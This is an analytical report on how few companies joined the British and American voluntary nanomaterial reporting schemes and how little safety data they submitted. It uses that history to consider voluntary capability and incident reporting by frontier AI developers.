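# What failed voluntary nanomaterial reporting predicts for dangerous capability disclosure

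## What were companies asked to report, in nanotechnology and in AI?

In a voluntary reporting scheme, a government or industry body invites companies to report on their products and does not penalise those that decline. Britain opened such a scheme for engineered nanomaterials in 2006, and the United States followed in 2008. Both governments wanted to learn what companies were making and what those companies knew about the hazards. Few companies responded, and several governments later made reporting mandatory, with penalties for failing to report. The companies that train the most capable AI models now publish accounts of what their models can do, partly under voluntary promises. How well the nanomaterial schemes predict what will happen to those promises depends first on what governments wanted to know in each case and who was to receive the information.

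### Why size can change a hazard

An engineered nanomaterial is deliberately made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is about 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) web page *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. In nanoscale form, a chemical can be stronger, lighter or more reactive than in bulk, which is why manufacturers want it. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* lists sunscreens, paints, metal-cutting tools, sports equipment and stain-free clothing among the products already on sale when EPA was planning its scheme.

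The properties that make a nanomaterial useful can also make it more harmful. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) reviewed the evidence on inhaling titanium dioxide, a white powder used in paint, paper, plastics and food. In one two-year experiment, rats that breathed ultrafine particles (under 100 nanometres) at an average of 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air developed significantly more lung cancer. In another, rats that breathed the coarser "fine" powder developed lung tumours at 250 milligrams per cubic metre, but not at 10 or 50.

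Surface area accounts for most of the difference. A sphere's surface area divided by its volume is 6/*d*, where *d* is the diameter, so particles one-tenth as wide have ten times as much surface for the same weight. When NIOSH expressed the dose as the total surface area of the particles in the lungs, the tumour results for both sizes fell on a single curve. NIOSH's *Occupational Exposure to Titanium Dioxide* (2011) therefore recommended a limit of 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre for the fine powder and 0.3 for the ultrafine. According to the report, NIOSH had never before issued separate guidelines for one chemical based on size.

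The human evidence is weaker. Two studies of exposed workers found no relationship between exposure and lung cancer, although male workers in one of them died of the disease more often than the general population. Still, a regulator who knew only a chemical's name and tonnage could not have told the two powders apart.

In the mid-2000s, companies knew which nanomaterials they made, how much they made, who handled them and whether anyone had tested them, but governments did not. EPA noted that nobody had yet tried to collect such information systematically. Denison (2007), in *Statement of Richard A. Denison*, told an EPA meeting on behalf of the campaign group Environmental Defense that hundreds of consumer products containing nanomaterials had already reached the market, yet there was still no more than "a cursory understanding" of which materials were in use, for what purposes and in what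 quantities.

### The British and American schemes

Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) launched its Voluntary Reporting Scheme on 22 September 2006 (Nanowerk, *UK launches reporting scheme to address nanotechnology uncertainties*, 22 September 2006). The scheme was to run until September 2008. Defra (2006) explained in a reply to a public consultation that the scheme was meant to gather evidence, alongside government research, for deciding what controls nanomaterials needed.

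Defra invited manufacturers, importers, commercial users, universities and waste handlers to report, and set no minimum tonnage. The scheme covered "free" materials, meaning those not fixed in a solid matrix, with two or more dimensions of up to 200 nanometres. The usual ceiling is 100 nanometres, but Defra accepted that novel effects can occur above it. The reporting form was long, but Defra called its contents indicative and did not expect anyone to complete every field. It also promised not to ask for new animal tests. A company that held data but preferred not to share them was supposed to say so.

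Secrecy mattered a great deal to the companies. Defra promised to treat everything it received as confidential business information, which it would not publish without the owner's agreement. The public would get quarterly updates in general terms. Some of the 37 respondents to the consultation had wanted compulsory reporting from the outset, and two feared that companies would use commercial sensitivity as a reason to choose which data to send. Defra answered that it did not have enough evidence to justify compulsion, though it was relying partly on volunteers for evidence that might do so.

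The American scheme rested on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which gives EPA the power to require reports, records and tests on chemicals and to restrict their use. The act does not cover foods, drugs, cosmetics or pesticides. EPA keeps an inventory of the chemicals in US commerce and treats those on it as "existing" and all others as "new". Unless an exemption applies, a company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. The chemical joins the inventory after EPA has reviewed the notice and production has begun. EPA can also require information about existing chemicals, but only by issuing a rule.

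For nanomaterials, reporting duties depended largely on whether EPA considered a substance new. EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) said the agency would decide this by molecular identity, which covers the atoms in a substance, the bonds between them and their arrangement, and would ignore particle size. Carbon nanotubes have no larger counterpart with the same molecular identity, so they could qualify as new. A nanoscale version of a chemical already on the inventory counted as an existing chemical, so its maker didn't have to notify EPA in advance, no matter how differently the small particles behaved. Denison thought this illogical. He pointed out that EPA already treated different crystal forms of titanium dioxide as different substances, and argued that it had ample authority to distinguish substances by physical properties as well.

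So there was a large class of materials about which EPA could learn little unless it wrote a rule or companies came forward. On 28 January 2008 it invited them to come forward, through the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. The launch notice, EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), divided the programme in two:

- **The Basic part** was for existing data. EPA wanted whatever a company knew or could reasonably find out about each material, ideally within six months. The list ran from particle size, surface area and shape to uses, production volume, workers' exposure, protective equipment, disposal and any toxicity tests.
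- **The In-Depth part** was for new data. Companies would sponsor tests on a smaller set of representative materials, following a plan that they and EPA drew up together.

EPA estimated that each Basic response would take about 154 hours and each In-Depth response 2,500 hours. It based its paperwork estimate on 240 Basic responses and 15 In-Depth ones. In return, EPA offered participants feedback and, unless they objected, a mention on its website. It rejected several commenters' suggestion that participants be exempt from any later reporting rules for nanomaterials.

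In September 2005, a work group of the National Pollution Prevention and Toxics Advisory Committee, which advised EPA, circulated a draft plan that would have required more of volunteers (NPPTAC, 2005). Companies in the Basic part would also have had to measure any missing physical characteristics of their materials, such as size distribution and solubility, and adopt basic precautions such as worker training. The Basic part that EPA launched involved no new measurements, and EPA merely encouraged companies without a risk management plan to consider writing one. This made it easier to join, but it also let a company with no safety data take part fully without producing any.

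### What AI developers report, and to whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments worry most about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause severe harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. As with nanomaterials, the company that makes the product learns of its dangers first. Regulators' more limited knowledge has already led to a gap in draft legislation. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act left out foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many AI products now run.

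Most of the information comes from two kinds of document. A capability report, often called a system card or model card, is a developer's account of what a model can do and how the developer tested it. An incident report is a notice to a government, an affected party or the public that an AI system caused harm or escaped its intended limits. Some of this reporting is voluntary, under promises such as those that leading developers made to the US government in 2023, but California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to report one category of event, the critical safety incident.

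Kolt and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a fuller system with three categories of information. The first, development and deployment, covers how a company trains a model, the computing power and data it uses, and where people use the model. The second covers risks and harms, including test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents, and "near misses" in which no harm occurred. The third covers mitigations, including technical safeguards, security and staff screening. These categories correspond fairly well to what EPA wanted to know about nanomaterials: what the product is, what harm it might do and what precautions its maker takes.

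Under the proposal, governments would receive everything, while other developers and independent experts would see the material on risks and mitigations but not the commercially sensitive details of development. A developer would have to contribute its own reports to receive those of others. The nanomaterial schemes had no such condition, so a company that stayed out of them could still read whatever EPA published.

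The two fields differ in ways that affect any comparison. A nanomaterial report went to a regulator, often in confidence, while a typical system card is a public document that customers, investors and rivals also read. Those readers give a developer reasons to publish that have little to do with regulation, and reasons to be careful about what it includes. A chemical company could also complete the Basic form from its files, whereas a developer usually has to run tests to find out what a new model can do, so a good capability report is closer to the In-Depth part.

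Incident reports have no close nanomaterial equivalent, because the two schemes collected information about materials, not accidents. The nearest AI precedent is the public AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI established. It held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and did not track near misses.

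### How to judge a voluntary scheme

The number of companies that joined a scheme is only one of four things worth knowing when judging whether it succeeded. To distinguish the four, suppose that ten companies make 100 nanomaterials between them. Four of the companies reply to a government's invitation, and together they report 20 materials.

*Participation* is the share of invited or eligible companies that report anything, here 40 per cent. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant materials, models or incidents that appears in the reports, here 20 per cent. *Selection* is a systematic difference between what companies report and what they leave out. Suppose that 30 of the 100 materials are loose powders that workers might inhale, but only two of the 20 reported materials are. A reader of the reports might conclude that 10 per cent of materials pose this problem, when the true figure is 30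 per cent. *Data quality* is how complete, checkable and useful for judging risk a report is. It would be a problem here if only five of the 20 reports described a toxicity test in enough detail for a scientist to check it.

Participation and coverage can differ widely. If one of ten companies made 80 of the 100 materials, and it alone replied and reported all of them, participation would be 10 per cent and coverage 80 per cent. The reverse could happen in AI if every frontier developer published a report on each model it sells but nothing on the models it uses only internally. Participation would then be 100 per cent but coverage would be incomplete, and if the internal models were the more capable ones, the reports would understate the danger. The American programme allowed this kind of gap from the start, because under the plan in NPPTAC a company could volunteer one material without reporting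 the rest.

The same advisers proposed how EPA should judge the results, after about two years. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) repeats their four tests:

1. the rate of participation;
2. the amount and quality of the information that participants supplied;
3. the adequacy and potential effectiveness of existing risk management practices;
4. the lessons of the experience, including which regulations, if any, needed to change.

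The list is sensible, but the work group's draft did not say what result would count as passing any of the tests. After a year, 29 companies and trade associations had reported. EPA could say that the programme "can be considered successful" and, in the next sentence, that many of the gaps in safety data remained.

The list also omits selection bias, at least by name. The work group expected most of the evidence for the evaluation to come from the participants' own submissions, perhaps with some interviews, but submissions alone cannot show how the companies that replied differ from those that did not. Two years later Denison, who had sat on the work group, warned that if only the more visible or more responsible companies took part, the information "could mislead more than it could assist". Checking whether participation was skewed in this way requires comparing the reports with an independent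 list of what is on the market.

All four tests apply to AI with little change. The first is what share of frontier developers report at all, and the second is whether outsiders can check the test results in a system card. The third is whether developers' stated safeguards work, and the fourth is what legislators should now require. AI reports also need an independent comparison, which is harder to get when a developer has told nobody outside the company that a model exists.

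## How many companies joined the voluntary nanomaterial schemes?

Very few companies joined. Britain's scheme drew 11 submissions in two years, and the American one drew 31 companies in about the same time. Neither government knew how many companies had something to report, so it is hard to say how poor these results were. The best evidence is a comparison EPA published in January 2009 of the materials companies had reported and those that seemed to be on the market. The reports covered between about a tenth and a third of that market, depending on whether one counts individual materials or the chemicals they are based on.

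### Britain

Defra published a count every quarter. By April 2007, about six months after the launch, it had received six submissions, four from industry and two from academia. *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007), one of the lawyer Lynn Bergeson's notes on the scheme, reports that Defra believed several more were on the way.

Three more industry submissions arrived that year, bringing the total to nine. Bergeson noted in *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (2007) that the total had not changed in the quarter before Defra's September 2007 report. It was still nine in December, according to Bergeson's *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (2008), and it remained nine in May 2008.

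Defra tried to revive the scheme. Its Advisory Committee on Hazardous Substances concluded in July 2007 that raising participation required better guidance, so Defra rewrote the guidance and planned to write to industry and researchers about the scheme's importance. In May 2008 it announced a telephone survey of selected companies and researchers. Anyone who wanted to report could get advice by telephone or a site visit (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). Defra then received two more submissions from industry.

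Denison (2009), in *Nano reporting goes mandatory*, put the final total at 11, which is Defra's own figure. EPA's interim report gave the same number, nine from industry and two from academia, citing Defra's seventh quarterly update. The blog CSEP Library (2009) also gave this breakdown and added that Defra had not yet released a final review.

In 2010 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked governments how their nanomaterial surveys had gone. The British entry in OECD's *Information Gathering Schemes on Nanomaterials* (2011) shows eight respondents, which is lower than Defra's earlier figure, and doesn't explain the difference. Most likely the OECD counted companies and institutions, while Defra had counted submissions, including more than one from a few organisations.

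By either count, more businesses commented on the scheme than joined it. Companies and trade associations sent 15 of the 37 replies to Defra's 2006 consultation.

Some companies may not have reported because they had no nanomaterials to report. Leatherhead Food International, a research and advice company for the food industry, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the very low response might reflect how little the food industry used nanotechnology (*Nanotechnologies and Food*, 2010). Britain's Food Standards Agency told the committee that it knew of only two food products on the British market that used nanotechnology, both of them dietary supplements. This is a reasonable explanation for the food industry, but Defra had invited companies in every industry to report.

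### The United States

EPA recruited on a larger scale. It wrote to, telephoned or met more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and presented the programme at more than 30 meetings. By the deadline for Basic reports in late July 2008, six months after the launch, 16 companies and trade associations had reported 91 nanomaterials. By 1 September, 21 had reported 106 materials, and by 8 December, 29 had reported 123. Another seven companies had promised to report.

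Most of those seven probably never did. In *Nanotechnology* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave later totals from EPA officials: 31 companies and 132 materials. That is only two more reporters than in December 2008, or four more if GAO left out the two trade associations that the earlier count included.

If all 31 were among the companies and associations EPA approached, participation was at most 19 per cent. The total was also far below the 240 Basic responses EPA had planned for.

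Some participants reported far more materials than others. In EPA's December 2008 list, one supplier, Strem Chemicals, reported 64 materials, about half of the total, including gold nanorods, several grades of magnesium oxide and many platinum and cobalt particles. Sixteen of the 29 reporters are listed with one material each. Some of them may have made only one, but EPA acknowledged that it could not be sure whether participants had reported everything they made.

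A count of reporters can also understate participation. The International Carbon Black Association and the Synthetic Amorphous Silica and Silicate Industry Association each appear as one reporter, although a trade association can represent many producers.

The In-Depth part, for new safety tests, did worse. EPA had assumed 15 responses, but only one company had agreed to join by July 2008 and four by December: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. The four had committed only in principle, because EPA did not plan to start discussing test design with them until early 2009.

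The four In-Depth volunteers offered carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle. EPA had confirmed in October 2008 that it would treat unlisted carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, which let it demand tests before commercial production. So at least three of the four volunteers offered to test materials over which EPA already had its strongest powers. EPA's list shows no In-Depth volunteer for nanoscale versions of ordinary chemicals such as titanium dioxide or silver, over which the agency had much weaker powers.

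EPA concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". GAO later overstated this conclusion, reporting that most companies were not inclined to supply information at all. Handing over existing files costs far less than paying for new experiments, and seven times as many companies and associations had done it by December 2008.

### How many companies had anything to report?

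A participation rate means little if many of the companies a government approaches do not handle nanomaterials. Neither the British nor the American figures show how common this was, because every respondent counted worked with nanomaterials. The figures therefore do not distinguish companies that ignored the invitation because they had no nanomaterials from those that had them but did not report.

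Surveys elsewhere did record the companies that answered "none". The table gives the figures governments supplied to the OECD. "Very low" means a response rate under 20 per cent, "low" under 40, "moderate" 40 to 60 and "very high" over 80. None of these governments mentioned a legal duty to reply.

| Survey | Respondents | Respondents working with nanomaterials | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
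| Britain | 8 | 8 | Very low |
| United States | 31 | 31 | Very low |
| Australia | 26 | 9 | Very low |
| Germany | 217 | 45 | Low |
| Denmark | 75 | 24 | Moderate |
| Japan (economy ministry) | 31 | 31 | Very high |

Only about a fifth to a third of the companies that responded to surveys in Australia, Germany and Denmark reported working with nanomaterials. This is partly because of how the surveys defined the subject. Germany's covered only engineered nanoparticles in powder form, and only above 10 kilograms a year, so a company working with a few grams could truthfully answer "none".

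If, likewise, only a third of the 150 or so companies that EPA approached handled nanomaterials, about 50 could have reported, and 31 reporters would be a majority. A third is almost certainly too low, because EPA found some of the companies through databases of nanomaterial suppliers and products. But the participation rate depends heavily on how many of the companies handled nanomaterials, and nobody knew that number.

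Japan's result also shows how much a response rating depends on who was asked. Its economy ministry heard from 31 companies, the same number as EPA, but rated its response "very high", while the American entry is "very low". The ministry had discussed its survey with industry and then sent it to individual companies, asking about six named materials manufactured for commercial use, including carbon nanotubes, titanium dioxide and carbon black. A response above 80 per cent implies that it expected fewer than 40 replies. EPA had invited anyone who made, imported, processed or used almost any nanoscale chemical.

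Other governments' response rates also give a rough idea of how many companies they asked. Germany received 217 replies, a response rate of under 40 per cent, which implies that it surveyed more than 540 companies. Australia received 26, a rate of under 20 per cent, which implies more than 130. Britain had eight respondents and a "very low" rate, which implies that Defra had more than 40 organisations in mind. These totals are inferred from broad bands that the governments chose for themselves, because the OECD did not print the number of companies each had invited.

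### How much of the market did the reports cover?

Coverage is a better test than participation here because it does not depend on who received a letter. EPA knew of no complete list of the nanomaterials on sale, so it built its own from two public databases and the submissions it had received by 1 September 2008.

EPA began with 2,084 entries from the Nanowerk Nanomaterials Database, which listed materials that suppliers offered for commercial or research use. It removed those outside the programme's scope and those it would treat as new chemicals, including carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms). That left 1,332 materials based on 199 existing chemicals. Many of the materials seemed to be research samples or made to order, so EPA considered only the 55 chemicals with at least five commercial forms in the database to be commercially relevant.

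The other database was an inventory of consumer products that the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, had compiled from manufacturers' claims. EPA could identify or reasonably estimate at least part of the chemistry in 467 of its 606 products. EPA counted 48 chemicals that appeared in at least one product.

After combining these lists with the submissions and removing duplicates, EPA counted 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Companies had reported 28 of them (31 per cent) to the programme. Submissions indicated commercial production for 15 of the 91 (16 per cent) and described only research and development for the other 13 reported chemicals. EPA wrote that "nearly two-thirds" of the chemicals had gone unreported, but 63 out of 91 is slightly more than two-thirds (69 per cent).

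EPA also estimated that the reports left out about 90 per cent of the individual nanomaterials probably on sale. Denison's organisation, the Environmental Defense Fund, used this estimate in its press release *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), describing the reports as covering less than 10 per cent of more than 1,000 materials.

Coverage figures of 31 per cent by chemical and 10 per cent by material can both be right, because one chemical can come in many nanoscale forms. EPA treated titanium dioxide particles 10 nanometres wide and particles 20 nanometres wide, with the same crystal structure, as two materials but one chemical. If companies sell a chemical in 20 forms and one company reports one form, coverage is 100 per cent by chemical but 5 per cent by material. The Nanowerk list had almost seven materials for each existing chemical,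 while the submissions had about two for each chemical reported, so coverage is higher when counted by chemical.

There were other ways to count, and they spread the results further:

| What is counted | Reported | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials on the OECD's priority list for safety tests | 12 | 14 | 86% |
| Existing chemicals probably on sale in nanoscale form | 28 | 91 | 31% |
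| The same chemicals, counting only reports of commercial production | 15 | 91 | 16% |
| Existing chemicals in nanoscale form, for sale or research | 34 | 234 | 15% |
| Individual nanomaterials probably on sale | not given | over 1,000 | about 10% or less |

EPA cited the coverage of 12 of the 14 materials on the OECD's list as evidence that the programme had captured materials "of global significance". But the list consists of broad types, such as silver nanoparticles and nanoclays, so one company's report is enough to count a whole type as covered. The Environmental Defense Fund said the reports covered one-seventh of the chemical structures in use or development, which matches the 34 out of 234.

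The count of individual materials is more relevant for judging hazards because, as the rat experiments with titanium dioxide showed, regulators may learn little about one grade of powder from a report on another. But counting materials can also exaggerate the gap. EPA treated each substance in each submission as a unique material, so two companies that reported the same powder would add two to the total. A regulator who only wants to know which substances are in commerce can reasonably count chemicals instead.

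### How reliable is the comparison?

EPA called its results preliminary and listed the weaknesses of both databases. Some of them make the market look bigger than it was, and coverage therefore worse:

- Nanowerk did not separate research products from commercial ones, regularly update whether materials were still available or verify suppliers' descriptions.
- The Wilson Center did not check that products contained the nanomaterials their makers advertised.
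- Both databases included goods from foreign companies, which EPA assumed might be available for import, and may have included cosmetics, pesticides and other products that the Toxic Substances Control Act does not cover.

But other weaknesses caused both databases to miss some suppliers. The Wilson Center was unlikely to list a product if its maker did not advertise the nanomaterial in it. Nanowerk left out whole groups of nanomaterials, including nanoclays and dendrimers (branching synthetic molecules).

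Four of the 15 chemicals that companies reported as commercial were in neither database. If the databases missed other commercial chemicals at the same rate, the true total would be closer to 120 than 91, and the 15 would be about 13 per cent of it. This is a rough guess, because the sample is only 15 chemicals and there is no reason to think they were typical. But it suggests that the omissions were serious, and that a better list would not necessarily have made the programme look better.

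The figures also depend on EPA's choices. EPA described the five-form threshold as a starting point for discussion. Dropping the test of commercial relevance brings in all 234 chemicals and lowers coverage to 15 per cent. EPA also left out carbon nanotubes. It had not decided how to group them and so counted each as a separate chemical, and Nanowerk alone listed more than 400. If EPA had included them, they would have outnumbered all the other chemicals.

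Late reports could not have changed the result much. Submissions covered 52 chemicals in September 2008 and 58 in December. Even if all six new chemicals had been among the 91 on EPA's list, coverage of the list would have reached only 37 per cent. In 2010 GAO still cited EPA's estimate that companies had reported only about 10 per cent of commercially available nanomaterials.

These figures do not account for quantity. A gram of gold particles for laboratories counts as much as a thousand tonnes of a powder for tyres or paint. In the surveys that the OECD collected, the materials most often handled by companies in amounts above 1,000 kilograms a year were titanium dioxide, carbon black and silicon dioxide, and the American programme received reports on all three. Its coverage may therefore have been much higher by weight than by number, but EPA's interim report does not estimate coverage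 by weight.

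## What did the nanomaterial reports contain, and what was missing?

Companies told EPA much about what their nanomaterials were and how they used them, but very little about whether the materials were harmful. According to EPA, most submissions described a material's physical and chemical properties, its actual or expected uses, the basic manufacturing process and the precautions in place. Very few included a study of toxicity or of environmental fate, which is what happens to a material after it escapes into air, water or soil. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) concluded that companies had supplied such data for at most a few per cent of the materials.

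The missing studies matter because risk depends on both exposure and toxicity. A regulator who knows how a factory uses a powder can work out who might inhale it, but not whether inhaling it would harm them.

### What a reader could learn from a submission

Companies could report in any format, but EPA offered a 16-page form, the *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program (NMSP) Optional Data Submission Form* (2008), with detailed questions about exposure. For each task, such as emptying bags or filling drums, the company was to enter the number of workers, the hours per day and days per year they spent on it, the physical form of the material and the protective equipment they used. Other pages covered impurities, production over the next 12 months, releases at each stage of the process and the reasons for choosing particular equipment. A reader could roughly estimate from a completed form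 how much of the material workers encountered.

The form had no table for toxicity results, so a company could fill in every table without providing any. Companies ticked boxes to show whether they were enclosing data on health effects, environmental effects or environmental fate, and attached any studies at the end. They could leave any answer blank, and the instructions stated in capital letters that companies did not need to do additional testing.

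EPA posted the non-confidential submissions online, along with edited versions of some confidential ones. Its *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* lists 24 files from 11 companies and trade associations. The longest are from the silica association (618 pages) and the carbon black association (414 pages), each covering one type of material. EPA told GAO that carbon black and certain silica nanoparticles were among the best-studied nanomaterials, so these associations probably had far more research to send than most companies did.

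Five of the 24 files are no longer than the blank form, which leaves little room for a full toxicity study. Strem Chemicals, which reported 64 materials, has a single file of 106 pages, or fewer than two pages per material if it covers them all. Page counts are a crude guide to quality, especially because companies could remove confidential pages, but they show how widely submissions varied.

DuPont's submission was one of the more substantial. It was also the first EPA received, arriving within days of the launch, according to Semiconductor Digest's *DuPont first to participate in EPA nano stewardship program* (2008). It covered Light Stabilizer 210, a titanium dioxide powder that protects plastics from ultraviolet light. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the powder is nanosized, according to the Wilson Center's Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies.

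DuPont sent a 52-page risk assessment worksheet that showed how it had assessed its own product. It could respond so quickly because it had already done the assessment. DuPont and EDF had developed a method for assessing the risks of nanomaterials, and EDF said at the method's launch that DuPont had tried it on three products, including the powder.

### Incomplete identities and research samples

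Some submissions did not fully identify the material. A company might report a coated particle without naming the coating, or a mineral without specifying its crystal structure. EPA grouped these materials by their core ingredient and planned to clarify the details later.

Such omissions make toxicity research harder to use. Experts told GAO that changing a nanomaterial's size by as little as 10 per cent may alter its toxicity. Some early studies of carbon nanotubes were difficult to compare with later work because they did not record the tubes' length. A good toxicity study is therefore of limited help to a regulator who cannot tell whether the material in a company's report is the one the scientists tested.

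Many of the materials existed only for research and development. EPA considered these reports useful because they showed which materials were approaching the market and where to direct its own research. But a laboratory sample usually exposes fewer people than a commercial product, and its supplier has less reason to pay for safety tests.

Strem's catalogue also skews the overall figures, because EPA's chart of the submissions shows the percentage of materials, not companies, with each kind of data. The other 28 reporters had listed only about 53 materials by December 2008, so Strem must have supplied around half of the 106 that EPA had received by September. If few of Strem's materials came with toxicity studies, the share of companies that supplied one could be noticeably higher than the share of materials that had one, but EPA did not publish a count by company.

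The chart also records only whether a submission included a type of data, not how good the data were. EPA said it had not yet analysed how useful or complete the entries were, and left that for its final report.

### Why was there so little safety data?

Test results were missing mainly because of how EPA designed the Basic part. In its launch notice, EPA wrote that it was "not requesting that participants in the basic program develop additional data", so a company that had never tested its material had no results to send.

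Some companies may also have had studies that they did not send. To prepare for this, EPA invited companies to explain why data were missing and planned to summarise their reasons in the interim report. EPA acknowledged in the report that there may be gaps in what each participant reported, but it did not include the summary, so a reader cannot tell a company that had no toxicity data from one that withheld them.

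EDF argued that the submissions confirmed how few nanomaterials had been sufficiently studied, but it also complained that EPA could not tell whether the information was complete or selective. If companies were selective, the absence of a study from the submissions does not prove that nobody had done it.

At least one important study reached EPA by another route. In July 2008 the chemical company BASF sent the agency the results of an experiment in which rats inhaled carbon nanotubes. The concentration at which the rats showed no effects was below 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre of air. BASF sent the study under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gives companies 30 days to report new, unpublished evidence of a possible substantial risk (Bergeson, 2008, *EPA Posts TSCA 8(e) Submission for Carbon Nano Tubes*).

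BASF also took part in the voluntary programme, where it reported seven materials. It identified four, none of which was a carbon nanotube, and kept the other three confidential. BASF had sent the study to EPA as the law required, so this doesn't mean it was hiding the result. But someone who read only the public part of the voluntary programme would not have learned of it.

Making the programme compulsory would not by itself have produced more tests. In *Out of Hibernation*, a commentary for the Center for Progressive Reform, Shudtz (2009) pointed out that EPA's legal power to demand existing data was of little use if companies had done no research. To order new tests, EPA first had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without hazard data. He did not mention that, according to GAO, EPA could also order tests on a chemical made in substantial quantities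 if people were substantially exposed to it or large amounts entered the environment. That option would have been more practical for a widely used powder than for a new material made by the gram. When EPA (2015) proposed a mandatory reporting rule for nanomaterials, it again asked for existing health and environmental data.

### What did companies keep confidential?

EPA let companies mark any item on the form as confidential business information (CBI), though it urged them to make as much public as possible. Nine of the 29 companies and associations that had reported by December 2008 withheld the identity of at least one material, and two of them also withheld their own names. EPA's list shows 16 materials only as "CBI". That is 13 per cent of the total, but about 30 per cent of the materials that did not come from Strem.

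EPA staff could read the confidential material, so confidentiality claims do not explain why the agency had so few toxicity studies, but they did limit what everyone else could learn. Dow Chemical reported three materials and Bayer one, but EPA's list of public files includes nothing from either company. Outside scientists could not check whether the companies had described their materials properly or chosen sensible precautions. EPA wrote that the claims restricted the detail it could give about any particular submission.

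Some secrecy was probably justified, because a competitor might learn a lot from a new material's exact composition. But companies also claimed confidentiality where it protected very little. BASF claimed the identity of its carbon nanotubes as confidential when it sent a study to EPA, but later fully identified them in a scientific paper on the same study. EDF (2009) suggested that BASF made the claim "because it could."

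That claim concerned a notice BASF had to file by law, not a voluntary report, but EPA applied the same act's confidentiality rules to both. EDF reported in *Shining a (partly shaded) light on nanomaterials that present "substantial risk"* that it had found eight such notices about nanomaterials, several of which hid the name of the substance or the sender. In one, an unnamed company reported lung tests in rats on a clay called sepiolite. DuPont had voluntarily reported a plastic containing sepiolite, but the public could not tell whether the tests had anything to do with that plastic.

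### How good were the British submissions?

Very little is known about the quality of the 11 British submissions. Outsiders could not read them because Defra had promised confidentiality. There appears to be no public assessment of how many included toxicity data or how thoroughly they described the materials, so it is unclear whether British companies reported better information than American ones.

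### Did the American programme succeed?

Halfway through the program, EPA argued in its interim report that participants had given it valuable information, particularly on uses and precautions, that it could not otherwise have obtained in less than a year. The submissions had also helped it find several companies that should have contacted it about their carbon nanotubes or fullerenes under the rules for new chemicals. Those materials then came under a review in which EPA could require tests and limit exposure.

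EPA's other evidence, that companies had reported 12 of the 14 materials on the OECD's list, was less convincing. The OECD wanted to test those materials to learn about their safety, but a company could report silver nanoparticles to EPA without adding anything to what scientists knew about their effects.

EDF and GAO concentrated on the gaps. EDF accused EPA of having "squandered precious time" on a scheme that knowledgeable people had warned would not work. GAO accepted that the programme had produced useful information about some materials, but found that missing exposure and toxicity data made the submissions less useful, since EPA had said these were two of the main things it needed to judge risk.

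The two sides were partly judging different things, which becomes clearer when their verdicts are set against the four tests that EPA's advisers had proposed in 2005:

| Test | For EPA's verdict | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 29 companies and associations within a year | EPA wanted a higher rate |
| Amount and quality of information | Most submissions covered properties and uses | Very few toxicity or fate studies |
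| Adequacy of existing precautions | Most submissions described them | Too little evidence to show whether they worked |
| Lessons for regulation | EPA learned where it might need mandatory powers | Its advisers had already recommended preparing to use them |

The critics were right about participation and safety data, and EPA largely agreed with them. In its report, EPA called for "additional progress" on all four tests, which is hard to reconcile with calling the programme successful.

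The third test is less clear-cut, and it gets little attention in EDF's press release or GAO's discussion of the programme. EPA learned what precautions companies were taking, but knowing that workers wear respirators does not show that the respirators keep out enough of the powder. Judging that requires exposure measurements and some idea of what level is harmful, and a number of submissions contained neither exposure nor hazard data. EPA also reported that no submission had yet given it cause to act against an unreasonable risk, but this was not very reassuring because there were so few toxicity studies.

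EPA's case is strongest on the fourth test. The advisers had wanted the programme to provide the information and experience needed for an overall approach to regulating nanomaterials. After a year, EPA knew which kinds of information companies readily supplied, and it said it would consider using its legal powers to obtain the rest. GAO later reported that EPA also planned to use the submissions to learn how companies were already using nanomaterials, which it needed to know before it could write a rule about new uses.

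Denison objected that EPA could have recognised sooner that it would need other means of obtaining safety data. He noted that more than three years earlier, the advisers had urged it to start preparing mandatory measures immediately, alongside the voluntary programme, because they did not expect volunteers to supply enough. The programme was reasonably successful as a first survey of the industry, but it was a slow way to confirm that need.

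EPA promised a fuller evaluation, due in January 2010, that would include the analysis of data quality it had left out of the interim report. The agency does not appear to have published this evaluation, which would have given the public EPA's assessment of how complete or useful the companies' answers were. When GAO completed its audit in May 2010, it still relied on the interim report and on updated totals from EPA officials.

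## Why did most companies stay out, and did the reporters differ from the rest?

Most companies probably stayed out because reporting took time and put trade secrets at risk, while not reporting had almost no consequences. British companies also complained that they could not tell which materials the scheme covered. The companies that reported to EPA were mostly producers and suppliers of nanomaterials, and included several of the world's largest chemical companies. Nobody knows whether their materials were safer than those of the companies that stayed out, because the comparison would require hazard data on unreported materials.

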